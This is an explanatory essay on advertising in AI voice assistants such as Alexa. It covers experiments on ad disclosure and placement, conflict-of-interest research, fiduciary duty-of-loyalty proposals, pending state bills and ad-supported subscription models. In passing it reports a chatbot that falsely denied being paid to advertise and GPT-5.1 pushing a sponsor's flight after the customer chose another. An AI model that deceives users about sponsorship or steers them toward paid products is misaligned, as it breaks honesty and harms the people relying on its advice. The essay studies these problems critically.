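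About half of the people shown the label on a chatbot's ads didn't notice it, and only three or four clicked on it. Across the ad groups, 67% to 88% of people noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. When the chatbot used the stronger of two language models, people rated it as more credible and helpful with hidden ads than without ads. Some apparently mistook the advertising links for references. Labeling the ads lowered that chatbot's ratings, even though many people missed the label.

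The chatbot inserted an ad whenever a product was remotely relevant, almost eight times per conversation on average. A commercial assistant would probably advertise less, which could make each ad less annoying but harder to spot. The label was small, and Tang and colleagues didn't set out to find the best design. Their result is a strong argument against a discreet link, but not much of a guide to how well a voice that plainly announces an ad would work.

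About 18 people asked the chatbot about the ads, far more than clicked on the link. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no. That person later wrote, "It LIED to me." On a speaker without a screen, asking is the easiest way to find out more, so the disclosure must include a truthful answer to "Is that an ad?" Alexa should also be able to say who paid and to repeat its original answer without ads.

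### Where a labelled ad belongs

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, tested where people prefer ads to appear in a chatbot's answer. They matched each of 258 conversations with an ad and placed the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. The answer and the advertised product stayed the same, but the ad's wording could change slightly to suit its position. Twelve students and researchers compared the versions in pairs, with and without a "Sponsored" label, and made 18,576 judgments.

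The researchers converted these choices into scores that add up to 100% for each condition. If people had no preference, every position would score 25%.

| Position of the ad | Overall preference without a label | Overall preference with a label |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the answer** | 13.2% | 17.6% |
| **Early in the answer** | 23.5% | 20.8% |
| **Late in the answer** | 35.2% | 25.2% |
| **After the answer** | 28.1% | 36.4% |

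People preferred an unlabeled ad in the later part of the answer, where it read smoothly. When the ad was labeled, they preferred it after the answer, so a label can make an ad within the answer feel intrusive.

Among labelled ads, those placed after the answer also scored highest when people chose which ad they would be more likely to click. An advertiser that has to label its ads may therefore lose nothing by placing them after the answer. The study didn't compare clicks on labelled and unlabelled ads, so it can't show how many clicks, if any, an advertiser loses by labelling.

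Putting the answer before the ad would suit a speaker even better than a screen. The ads had a median length of 25 words, which takes about ten seconds to say. If the ad came first, a cook would have to listen to all of it before learning how long to boil the rice. Alexa could instead answer the question, say "Now an ad", and then make its offer. The listener could interrupt the ad or walk away without missing the answer.

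Ai and colleagues measured what people preferred, not whether they recognised the ads, and they tested only text. They also found that language models were poor substitutes for people as test subjects. Eight leading models changed their verdicts in 31% of cases on average when the two versions swapped places, and even the most consistent model did so in 24%. A company therefore has to test its labels on people to find out whether they work.

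Such a test would be easy to run on speakers. Three groups could hear the same offer of a blender with no label, a label before it or a label after it. Researchers would record who accepted, then ask participants whether they thought anyone had paid for the suggestion. Under standard statistical assumptions, about 170 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 65% in the share who recognized the offer as an advertisement.

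### Whether disclosure can make advice worse

A label may not protect listeners even if they all notice it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar seen only briefly from a distance. Each person got advice from someone who had examined the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. In half the cases with this conflict of interest, the estimator learned how the adviser was paid.

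Advisers with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggested about $20 on average, and the people they advised guessed about $17. When the conflict was disclosed, the advice rose to about $24 and the guesses to about $18. People became more sceptical and took about $6 off the advice instead of $3, but this was not enough to offset the $4 increase in the advice. Disclosure left the advisers better off and the people they advised worse off.

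Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Some may have exaggerated to make up for the scepticism they expected, and others may have felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned. The managers who write a language model's instructions might feel the same freedom, even if the model does not, and could treat a label as permission for a harder sell. Nobody seems to have tested whether companies behave this way with assistants.

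Listeners can't tell from the words "This is an ad" how biased a suggestion is, so they can't correct for the bias accurately. The words are the same whether the sponsored product costs $5 more than a similar one or $750 more, like the flights in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Stating the price of a comparable unsponsored product would help much more, although the company would still choose the comparison.

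Later experiments suggest that the harm depends on the circumstances. In *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013), Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found that disclosure had no significant effect. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advisers less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow their advice, because refusing might look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

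Few people worry about insulting a smart speaker, so this pressure is probably weaker with Alexa. It might return if a child or guest is listening, or if a friendlier assistant makes refusal feel rude. Giving users a short time to cancel an order without explaining why would help in either case.

Disclosure can also change which conflicts of interest an adviser accepts. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and more of them avoided it when they had to disclose it. Amazon has the same choice each time it decides whether to sell a place in Alexa's answers, but its advertising revenue gives it a much stronger reason to keep the conflict. A plain spoken label would make avoiding the conflict more attractive only if it drove away enough buyers or users to outweigh that revenue.

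Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found in a 2009 experiment that disclosure reduced bias when people could also punish a misleading adviser at some cost to themselves. Alexa users can punish Amazon by switching to another assistant, but switching is much harder once their lights and locks run through Alexa.

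## What a duty of loyalty would require

A company that labels a suggestion as sponsored can still choose the suggestion that pays it the most. A duty of loyalty would require the company to put the listener's interest ahead of its own. Doctors, lawyers and trustees already owe duties of this kind, and legal scholars have argued for more than a decade about whether technology companies should too.

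### How loyalty works in ordinary law

In law, someone who owes a duty of loyalty is a fiduciary, and the person they act for is the principal or beneficiary. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, uses medicine to explain why people need this protection. Patients can't judge most treatments for themselves, so an unscrupulous doctor could sell them expensive ones that do no good.

The UK Supreme Court set out the main rules in *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), a case about hidden commissions on car loans. Fiduciaries must not put themselves in a position where their own interest conflicts with the principal's, and they must not profit from their position. The principal can agree to either, but only after learning all the material facts.

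Suppose a pianist hires an agent to find a good second-hand piano, and a dealer secretly gives the agent £200 for recommending one from its showroom. The agent has broken both rules, even if the piano is excellent and fairly priced. A vague warning that the agent "may receive a commission" would not excuse this, because partial disclosure is no defence. The dealer has also committed bribery under English civil law, and the pianist can recover the £200 from the dealer without proving any loss. The UK Supreme Court kept this strict remedy because it deters bribery.

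Some relationships, such as that between a trustee and a beneficiary, are always fiduciary. Others become fiduciary when one person knowingly takes responsibility for another's affairs, by express promise or by conduct, and knows or should realise that the other will expect loyalty. It isn't enough that one person trusts or depends on the other, because the court regards trust and dependence as results of a fiduciary relationship rather than reasons to find one.

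### What an ordinary seller owes

The customers in *Hopcraft* bought cars on credit that the dealers arranged. The lenders paid the dealers a commission, and the customers either didn't know about it or knew only that there might be one. The customers argued that the dealers owed them loyalty and that the commissions were bribes.

The court disagreed, because each party was pursuing its own interest. A dealer's offer to find a suitable loan would not have made a reasonable onlooker think it had stopped trying to make a profitable sale. Mondaq's *Shifting Gears* reports that the court likened the dealer to a waiter recommending wine, a shop assistant or a search engine. Their recommendations must not be fraudulent, but they don't have to favor the cheapest option.

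One customer, Mr Johnson, still won under a different law, which lets courts reopen unfair credit agreements. His dealer's commission was 25% of the amount he borrowed and 55% of the total charge for credit. On a loan of £1,000, that would mean about £455 in interest and fees, of which £250 would go to the dealer. The paperwork also falsely suggested that the dealer was choosing from a panel of lenders, when one lender had the right of first refusal. The court ordered that lender to pay Mr Johnson the commission with interest.

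According to *The Motor Finance Litigation* (Whayman, 2026), consumer credit law now deals with these secret commissions. That helps borrowers, but someone who buys a pizza on a speaker's poor suggestion hasn't taken out a loan and would need to rely on more general rules against misleading people.

### Balkin's information fiduciaries

Jack Balkin, a professor at Yale Law School, introduced the modern idea of an "information fiduciary" in 2014 and developed it in a 2015 lecture on privacy and free speech, which became an article (Balkin 2015). An information fiduciary is a person or business that deals in information and must act in a trustworthy way in someone else's interest. Doctors and lawyers already qualify, because they learn their clients' secrets and could misuse them. Balkin would add companies such as Google and Facebook, which would owe their users duties of care, confidentiality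 and loyalty.

Companies would owe this duty because people depend on them and are vulnerable to them. According to the abstract of Balkin's later restatement of the theory, reproduced in *Fiduciaries* (2020), companies use personal data to predict and control what people do, and sell others access to those people. The proposal also covers advice. Balkin warns in *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy* that a company's relationships with those who want to influence its users can leave its advice "inconspicuously warped". A restaurant that pays to be Alexa's dinner suggestion has such a relationship with Amazon.

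The fiduciary label also has a constitutional purpose. In the United States, the First Amendment limits how the government can regulate speech, and companies could argue that their recommendations are speech. Balkin responds that the government has somewhat more freedom to regulate fiduciaries because of their position. For example, a state can punish a lawyer for revealing a client's secrets, even though the lawyer does so by speaking.

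### Richards and Hartzog's duty of loyalty

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, also law professors, propose a duty specifically for data and technology. In *Legislating Data Loyalty*, they say organisations should not process data or design technologies in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Their target is self-dealing, which means using a position of trust for one's own benefit. The Berkman Klein Center's notice *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2020) describes their proposal as a "no conflict" rule for technology companies.

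A general duty like this would be hard to apply by itself, so Hartzog and Richards (2022), in *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*, suggest more specific rules for five activities: collecting data, personalising services, controlling others' access to data, influencing people, and mediating between them. Amazon's pizza advertisement involves at least two of these, since Alexa uses remembered toppings to personalise an offer meant to influence what the user orders.

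Richards and Hartzog, in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, would also let the law presume that certain practices are disloyal unless the company proves otherwise. This could work well for paid suggestions. A customer can't find out what Alexa would have suggested if nobody had paid, but Amazon can, so it makes sense to require Amazon to prove that the payment made no difference.

### Loyalty in the assistant itself

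The proposal closest to smart speakers is *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020), which uses Alexa, Siri and similar assistants as its main examples. Under this proposal, an AI system is loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes any that remain obvious, and puts users first. Users or auditors should be able to see the system's objectives, and ideally users could adjust them, for instance by giving more weight to price than to speed.

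They reject disclosure as a complete answer. If companies can keep their conflicts of interest and only have to declare them, the declarations will appear either in terms of service that nobody reads or in notices so frequent that people ignore them. They also think a loyal assistant could be more useful than a disloyal one, because people would tell it more. Someone who knows that Alexa won't use their money worries to sell them a loan can ask it for help with a budget.

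Aguirre and colleagues argue that an assistant could be even more loyal than a lawyer, since software has no salary or pride to protect. But the company that runs the software has its own interests to protect. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a platform that secretly instructs its shopping agent to favour certain sellers even when they charge more, much as in the flight experiments described earlier. The paper treats this as a breach of the loyalty a human agent would owe, because the user doesn't get the full benefit of the agent's work.

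### Lange's promise by design

All these proposals need a reason why a company that never promised loyalty should owe it. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers do make such a promise, through the design of their products. An assistant that seems attentive and concerned for its users invites them to rely on it. Lange considers this invitation an undertaking to act in their interest, which binds the developer even if the terms of service deny it.

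The undertaking is stronger when an assistant has a purpose such as advice or emotional support, when its design encourages people to share a lot about themselves, and when people use it for a long time. By these tests, the owner of an original Echo who uses it only as a kitchen timer has a weak claim to loyalty, much weaker than that of someone who has talked to Alexa+ for a year about meals, money and the children's homework. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant that people use for months and entrust with personal details meets all three tests.

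Developers that cross this threshold must eliminate their conflicts of interest if they can. If they can't eliminate a conflict, they must neutralise it so that it doesn't affect their decisions. If they can't do that either, they must stop the activity. For the pizza suggestion, Amazon could eliminate the conflict by refusing payment from restaurants. It could try to neutralise the conflict by keeping payments out of the information and goals given to the people and software that choose restaurants. If the money still influenced the choice, Alexa would have to stop recommending restaurants.

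Conflicts of interest are harder to neutralise in an AI assistant than in a human adviser. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, so a firm can remove the commission and keep the adviser. But developers may train an assistant to increase whatever earns them money, such as the time people spend with it, and Lange notes that current methods make it hard to separate this aim from the assistant's advice.

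Lange does not ask companies to give up profit. Learning from evidence of what benefits users creates no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide, and relying on them becomes disloyal if a company knows they are misleading but doesn't fix the problem because doing so would reduce engagement. The clear conflict comes from measures tied to customer retention or revenue. Under this standard, a bandit system may learn which of Alexa's suggestions people later found useful, but not which sold the most subscriptions.

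### Why a conflict can be a breach without harm

Lange holds that a developer breaches its duty of loyalty when its interest in revenue shapes what its assistant does, even if no user ends up worse off. Lange compares this to a trustee who invests the trust's money in a business that she personally profits from. Even if the beneficiaries gain from the investment, she has done wrong, because they were entitled to a decision that her own interests had not influenced.

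The rule makes more sense when customers can't check the advice, though it may seem harsh on a company whose customers are happy. An assistant could say "How about a pepperoni pizza?" whether it was designed to ignore revenue or to pursue little else. If users had to prove harm, they would need to know what Alexa would have said if revenue had played no part, and only Amazon could tell them.

The rule also makes it unnecessary to decide whether each suggestion was good. A court would ask whether revenue influenced the choice, which is still difficult to determine, though company records can help. Lange would have developers record their reasons for decisions that affect users, so that independent reviewers could examine them.

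### The objection from shareholders

The best-known critics of Balkin's proposal, Lina Khan (who later chaired the FTC) and David Pozen, argue in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that the proposal doesn't fit the companies it is meant for. Many of them, including Amazon, are Delaware corporations, whose directors owe duties to shareholders. Suppose Amazon could earn an extra $100 million a year by having Alexa suggest restaurants that pay for the mention, somewhat to users' detriment. Loyalty to users would require Amazon to forgo money that loyalty to shareholders would seem to require it to take.

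A duty of loyalty strong enough to change what companies do would set directors against their shareholders. Khan and Pozen, as quoted in LPE Project's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, conclude that the model could cure "at most a small fraction" of the problems with online platforms, and only by undercutting directors' duties, the principles of fiduciary law, or both. Piety, in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, agrees that supporters have been vague about how to reconcile loyalty to users with loyalty to shareholders.

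The law professor Andrew Tuch defends the model in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020). A simple reply to the objection is that directors may pursue profit only within the law. A factory's directors can't dump waste into a river to save shareholders money. Banks that manage trusts also have shareholders, but they must invest the trusts' money for the beneficiaries.

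This reply works if a legislature imposes the duty in clear terms. It works less well if a company merely promises to be loyal, because its directors could drop the promise when it became expensive. Either way, managers' financial incentives stay the same. If their bonuses depend on advertising revenue, they will probably interpret "best interests" as loosely as the law allows.

### The objection that too little would change

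Khan and Pozen's other main worry is that talk of loyalty encourages an "enervating complacency" about the power of online platforms and leads people to give up on stronger regulation too soon. A company could accept a mild duty of loyalty and still collect as much data and control as much of the market as before. Open Markets Institute's *"Information Fiduciaries" Idea Won't Fix Platform Monopolies* noted in 2019 that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, appeared to have endorsed the idea, which suggests that he didn't expect it to ruin his business.

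The objection applies clearly to smart speakers. Even if Alexa gave perfectly loyal advice about dinner, Amazon would still own the shop, the music service, the advertising business and the records of what people buy. Aguirre and colleagues partly agree with the critics and argue that loyal assistants would need a different business model. Lange proposes the duty as a supplement to regulation and competition policy.

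Other supporters say the critics take the word "fiduciary" too literally. Privacy scholar Daniel Solove explains on the TeachPrivacy blog that he proposed adapting ideas from fiduciary law to privacy, not applying that law directly. In the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties*, Harold Feld similarly values Balkin's theory as a guide for writing privacy laws, but not as a legal relationship for courts to enforce.

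Richards and Hartzog have had to answer opposite complaints about their proposed duty of loyalty, that it would entrench the data-driven business model and that it would end targeted advertising. Which complaint is more accurate depends on how strictly a law defines loyalty. A law that forbids only suggestions that seriously harm users would allow most of Alexa's advertising, while a ban on all conflicts of interest would end it.

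### Does a shop's speaker promise anything?

The strongest objection to imposing this duty on Amazon is that it never offered to be anyone's loyal adviser. Amazon is a shop, and people who buy an Echo know that. In *Hopcraft*, the court said it can't readily infer a promise of selfless loyalty from someone with an obvious financial interest in making a deal. The car buyers relied on their dealers, and the commissions were at least partly hidden, but neither fact created a duty of loyalty. Amazon could make the same argument about a customer who asks its speaker to order paper towels.

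Erickson and Lange would reply that an assistant isn't an ordinary salesperson. Erickson argues that companies take on responsibilities like an adviser's when they design software to behave like one. The duty would fall on the companies that design and deploy the assistant, Erickson says in answer to the objection that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty.

The court's reasoning also leaves some room for this reply. One reason the dealers owed no loyalty was that arranging the loan was part of selling the car, not a separate service. Someone who asks Alexa for dinner ideas or help with a science project isn't buying anything, so the advice looks more like a separate service. But the court would also consider the terms of the contract, although Lange thinks a company can't use them to escape the duty. It would also look for signs that Amazon had set aside its own interests. An English court would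 probably side with Amazon today, though American courts don't have to follow English ones. The objection is much weaker against a new statute, because a legislature can impose a duty on companies that haven't promised anything.

### Ads in return for a low price

Some people would accept ads in return for a cheaper assistant. Aguirre and colleagues acknowledge that consumers have often chosen speed, convenience or a low price over transparency and privacy, and they doubt that demand alone will produce loyal assistants. They also worry that only people who can afford a loyal assistant would get one. A strict duty of loyalty could make this worse if it ended the free or cheap versions that poorer households use.

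Fiduciary law partly answers this objection, because principals can consent to a conflict of interest. But they have to know all the material facts, which is a much higher standard than agreeing to terms of service. Even the best spoken label may not meet that standard, because it reveals that there was a payment but not its size or which product it displaced.

People who accept advertising may also not realise that it could make the assistant's recommendations worse, as well as adding ads after them. A household could sensibly accept the added ads in return for $5 off its monthly bill. To decide whether to accept worse recommendations, it would need some idea of how much they would cost it, and Amazon hasn't published anything that would help it find out.

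### Four standards and three suggestions

People who disagree about loyalty often have different standards in mind. The least demanding standard is that Alexa must not deceive anyone about what it offers. A disclosure standard adds that the listener must know who profits before choosing. A standard that puts the user's interest first requires Alexa to suggest what it would if the company earned nothing from any option, so the weight on revenue, w, is zero in the earlier scoring model. The strictest standard forbids the company to have any financial stake in the choice.

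| | No deception | Disclosure | User's interest first | No conflict at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A reminder that the bedroom light is on** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if it is worth the interruption | Allowed |
| **An offer of Amazon Music after a timer** | Allowed if the terms are clear | Allowed if it is clear that Amazon profits | Allowed only if nothing else, including silence, would be better for the user | Not allowed |
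| **A Papa Johns pizza after a request for dinner ideas** | Allowed if Alexa doesn't present it as an impartial choice | Allowed if Alexa first says that Papa Johns paid | Allowed only if Alexa would have suggested it without payment | Not allowed |

The reminder meets every standard except possibly Lange's. Lange would see a conflict in reminders too if Amazon issued them mainly to keep people using Alexa.

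The music offer meets the two weaker standards if it is worded honestly and states clearly who profits, but putting the user first is more demanding. In the earlier scoring example, the timer reminder was worth more to the average cook than the music offer, even when the offer was better targeted. The offer would pass only for someone who had no use for the reminder, or who wanted a music service enough to value the offer more.

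The pizza example shows how putting the user first differs from banning conflicts of interest. Suppose a Papa Johns pizza is worth $3 more to the user than it costs, and one from a local pizzeria is worth $5 more. A clearly labelled suggestion of Papa Johns satisfies the disclosure standard, but it doesn't put the user first because it leaves them $2 worse off than the better choice would. If the figures were reversed, Papa Johns would be the right suggestion and the payment would have done no harm, but the strictest standard would still forbid it.

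Putting the user first gives the most sensible verdicts, but it is the hardest standard to enforce, because someone has to work out what Alexa would have said without the financial incentive. It also requires a view of what is good for people. A user who is trying to lose weight might ask for pizza, and few people would want Alexa to refuse. Erickson argues that a fiduciary assistant should advise people without acting as a moral authority, and could warn them about a risk while still giving them what they asked for. Aguirre and colleagues suggest narrowing the problem by separating clear disloyalty, such as a worse recommendation that earns the company a kickback, from cases where the user's interests are uncertain.

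A ban on conflicts is much easier to check, since an inspector only has to ask whether the company stood to gain, but it would stop some offers that people would like. Richards and Hartzog's presumption falls between the two. The law could treat a paid suggestion as disloyal unless Amazon showed that Alexa would have made it without being paid, and users could still ask to hear paid offers.

### Whose interests count in a shared home

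Lawyers usually know who their client is, but it can be unclear whom a kitchen speaker should be loyal to, because it may serve two parents, a teenager, a small child and a guest. If one parent is trying to save money and the other wants a takeaway, a dinner suggestion that serves one will disappoint the other, whichever of them asked.

In *Hopcraft*, the UK Supreme Court noted that one fiduciary can have several principals whose interests compete. A trustee may have to decide which members of a family get money, for example, and fulfils the duty by deciding in a disinterested way. When a family disagrees about dinner, a loyal assistant could likewise suggest a cheap recipe one night and a takeaway the next, or ask the family what they prefer. The disagreement wouldn't justify letting a restaurant pay to decide the matter.

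It is less clear who can consent to a conflict of interest. The account holder might agree to sponsored suggestions in return for a discount, but a guest who asks for a restaurant recommendation hasn't agreed and doesn't get the discount. Read strictly, the consent rule would require agreement from each person Alexa advises, which is impractical in a busy kitchen. A paid suggestion to a five-year-old is harder still, because the child can't give informed consent and the parent may not be in the room.

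The proposals offer little guidance on how an assistant should be loyal to several users at once. Aguirre and colleagues accept that an assistant could be loyal to a group, but think the label fits less well when the members' preferences are hard to combine. Lange's account covers the relationship between a developer and each individual user, and leaves conflicts between users for later work.

### Bills that would impose a duty of loyalty

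No current law appears to impose a duty of loyalty on a company just for running an AI assistant. Erickson found in May 2026 that fiduciary duty did not extend to conversational AI. According to Open Markets Institute, Democratic senators introduced a bill in December 2018 based on Balkin's proposal, but Congress didn't pass it.

North Carolina has come closest to applying a duty of loyalty to assistants. Senate Bill 624, proposed in 2025, combined the duty with a licence for chatbots that deal substantially with health information. The bill was still in committee in March 2026, according to *Paging Dr. Chatbot* in the Wake Forest Law Review. Public Citizen's tracker of state bills, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, lists the bill's subject as "Duty of Loyalty", while many of the other bills it lists aim to protect minors.

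Senator Burgin then introduced a similar measure, Senate Bill 963, which went to a Senate committee in May 2026 and doesn't appear to have gone further. The bill, North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), would bar companies from processing data or designing chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict" with the best interests of people who trust them. It would also bar companies from influencing those people towards results against their best interests, and require loyalty when personalising content. These rules closely resemble Hartzog and Richards's. The bill covers generative AI that converses by text, sound or pictures, so it should apply to Alexa+ but perhaps not to all of the original Alexa.

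This duty is closest to the standard that puts the user first, but it allows small conflicts. Steering someone to a pizza that is $2 worse for them might not be a "significant" conflict, but steering them to a flight that costs $750 more probably would be. The bill would protect any user who gives a company personal information, even involuntarily, which should include a guest who talks to the speaker. It is less likely to protect a friend whom a wearable only overhears, because the friend isn't a user.

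Another part of the bill would work badly on smart speakers. At the start of each interaction, the company would have to explain in fewer than 300 words that the chatbot isn't human, and get the user's explicit consent to continue. A notice close to that limit would take about two minutes to read aloud. Even a short version would be tiresome for a cook who only wants to set a timer, and after a week most people would probably agree without listening.

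Senator Batch tried to add much the same duty of loyalty to a different bill through the North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026), but the Senate tabled the amendment.

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, introduced in October 2026, takes a different approach. It would treat chatbots as consumer products and make companies liable when their use injures someone, even if the companies had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). A user would have to suffer an injury to benefit from this rule, whereas a company can breach a duty of loyalty without injuring anyone. Paying slightly too much for a pizza may not count as an injury. The bill's limits on using chat logs for advertising could matter more for Alexa, because they might stop it from using someone's remembered toppings to sell them a Papa Johns pizza.

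## Ways to separate advice from selling

Few companies will voluntarily accept a duty of loyalty, but there are less sweeping ways to separate advice from selling. Users can pay for the assistant themselves, companies can keep advertisers from influencing the answers, and regulators can ban certain payments. Most of the evidence on these arrangements comes from chatbots, financial advice and simulated shops, because hardly anyone has tried them on a speaker.

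### Paying to avoid ads

A company that earns its money from subscriptions has less reason to recommend whatever pays it most. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) announced that ads would appear in the chatbot on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan, but not on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), people on the free plan can also avoid ads by accepting fewer messages a day.

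A Go subscriber therefore pays and still sees ads. OpenAI promises to always offer an ad-free paid plan, but *ChatGPT Shows Ads* points out that the promise still allows ads on other paid plans.

Alexa users don't appear to have even this choice, since neither Prime nor the monthly fee for Alexa+ is known to remove the ads. EMARKETER has speculated that Amazon might divide Alexa+ into plans with and without ads, though it says this would leave Amazon with a smaller audience to sell to advertisers.

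An ad-free plan can affect everyone else's service too. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model a company that sets the quality, ad load and price of each of its plans together. A user's benefit is:

U = θ·q·(1 − δα) − T

Here θ is how much the user values good answers, from 0 to 1, q is the quality the company supplies, and T is the price. The ad load α runs from 0 (no ads) to 1 (the maximum). At the maximum, ads reduce quality by a share δ, for example by biasing recommendations or making people reluctant to share personal details. The paper cites a survey of 1,000 American users in which 27% said ads would make them less willing to use personalisation.

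The company's profit from that user is:

T + λqα + r(α − α²/2) − q²/2

The λ term is the extra ad revenue from better service, since a more capable assistant can match ads to people more accurately. The r term is the ad revenue that doesn't depend on quality, and the last term is the cost of computing.

Because subscribers can switch plans, the quality of one plan affects what the company can charge for another. If the company improves a cheap plan, it has to lower the premium price to keep some premium subscribers from moving down. If ads make the middle plans worse, it can charge more for the premium one.

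With one of the paper's sets of values (δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2, r = 0.15), the formulas divide users into four groups.

| Users, from those who value quality least | What they get | Compared with a company that sells only subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| **First 25%** | No useful service | No change |
| **Next 42%** | Service with a full load of ads | Better off |
| **Next 18%** | Service with some ads | Worse off |
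| **Top 15%** | Service without ads | Worse off |

If the company sold only subscriptions, half of all users would get no useful service. Advertising extends useful service to another quarter of users. The top group gets the same service either way, but pays about 5% to 8% more for it when the other plans carry ads.

Ji and colleagues also find that a moderate limit on ads can be better for users than a ban or no limit. In an example where ads do more damage (δ = 0.9, λ = 0.5, r = 0.18), capping the ad load at 78% of the maximum gives users about 18% more total benefit than a ban and 55% more than no limit. The cap makes the cheaper plans more useful while keeping some of the ad revenue that pays for them.

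Not every cap helps. In the same example, some tighter caps are worse for users than a ban, because the company stops funding good service for people on the cheapest plans while ads still spoil the middle plans. When some users already get no useful service, as in the table, even a slight tightening from no limit makes users worse off overall.

The model describes a monopoly whose customers know how much the ads worsen each plan. Alexa users can't easily learn this, because they can't hear what the assistant would have recommended without advertisers. A household might therefore refuse to pay for an ad-free plan that was worth the money. An ad-free plan might also still include upsells, if Amazon didn't count offers of its own music service as advertising.

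### Keeping ads out of the answer

OpenAI's main promise about its free plan is "answer independence", meaning ads don't influence what ChatGPT says. It labels each ad and separates it from the answer. In one of its examples, someone planning a potluck dinner gets general tips, followed by a sponsored listing for an enchilada kit. OpenAI chooses ads using the topic of the conversation, past chats and past responses to ads, but gives advertisers only totals, such as views and clicks. It also says it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

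In March 2026 OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of trust and that few people were dismissing them, but it gave no figures. Trust is also a poor test of independence, because users who can't detect a bias have no reason to lose trust. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, people rated one chatbot as more credible when its answers contained hidden ads.

By the end of August, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to Ji and colleagues. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust a model's answers if its developer trained it to generate advertising revenue. Even if no advertiser influenced any particular answer, a company that rewarded its model for conversations that led to ad clicks might teach it to turn questions about cooking into questions about what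 to buy.

MediaPost's *Simo* reports that ChatGPT users can ask it to assess an advertised product based on the information it has about them. Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who announced the ads, believes this will reinforce neutrality. An outsider could test whether it does by asking about the same product with and without the ad on screen and recording how often ChatGPT advises against buying it.

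OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised this guidance around five values in October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists among them helping people pursue what matters to them, being truthful about what the model knows and does, and strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves. A model that lived up to these values would tell a traveller about the cheaper flight. An earlier version, from February 2025, told models more directly not to pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI as a goal in itself.

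But the Spec lets other companies direct the model within limits that OpenAI sets, so OpenAI's promise about ads in ChatGPT doesn't determine what a booking site can tell the same model to do. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 such instructions, it usually brought up the sponsor's flight even after the customer had chosen another. They ran those tests before the October revision, but in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the revision alone is weak evidence that the models would now behave differently.

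According to Snyder's *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, OpenAI's biggest competitors presented themselves as ad-free and ran Super Bowl commercials that portrayed ads as a threat to chatbots' integrity. One of them, Anthropic, said in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of ads. This promise is easier to check than answer independence, because a single ad would break it. But Anthropic can change its policy, and its promise about its own app doesn't bind a shop that builds an assistant on its model.

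### When the suggestion is the ad

Ads are harder to separate from answers when an assistant speaks without being asked. When a cook asks Alexa for a timer and then hears an offer of a pizza, nobody has paid to influence how Alexa confirms the timer, but money affects whether Alexa says anything more.

In the earlier scoring model, answer independence would mean giving revenue no weight when choosing the answer. This would not prevent ads that aren't useful enough to the listener to justify the interruption. To protect the listener's time, the software that decides whether to speak would also have to ignore what advertisers pay. It would then speak only when it had something useful to say, which would leave hardly any room for paid remarks.

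A company could make exceptions for people who have asked about products. If someone asked for dinner ideas, Alexa would choose its own suggestions before the advertising software received the request. It would read those suggestions out, then introduce an ad. The user would hear at least one answer that no restaurant had paid for, and an inspector could use the company's records to check that this order was followed. This would work less well if Amazon kept Alexa's own suggestions vague to make the ad sound better, or if it took a commission on the restaurants in both the suggestions and the ad.

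Some moments are unsuitable for any ad. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated in November, take account of both the content and the context of a conversation, and treat sensitive personal contexts separately from content that might embarrass a brand. ChatGPT can use the written conversation to judge this, but a speaker that volunteers an offer after a timer may have only one short request to use, and no way to detect that the family in the kitchen has just had bad news.

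### Asking before advertising

Amazon could leave commercial suggestions off until the user turns them on. Most of Alexa's suggestions are now on by default, but its price alerts already require the user to choose which product to follow. The same approach could suit someone who asks to be told when Beck plays nearby but doesn't want suggestions about pizza.

Making commercial suggestions opt-in limits when the company's conflict of interest can affect the user, though the conflict remains. No published trial seems to have measured how many speaker owners would choose these suggestions, or whether they would buy better things as a result. The number would probably be low because people tend to keep default settings. An advertiser would object that some people who never turned the setting on would have enjoyed the offers.

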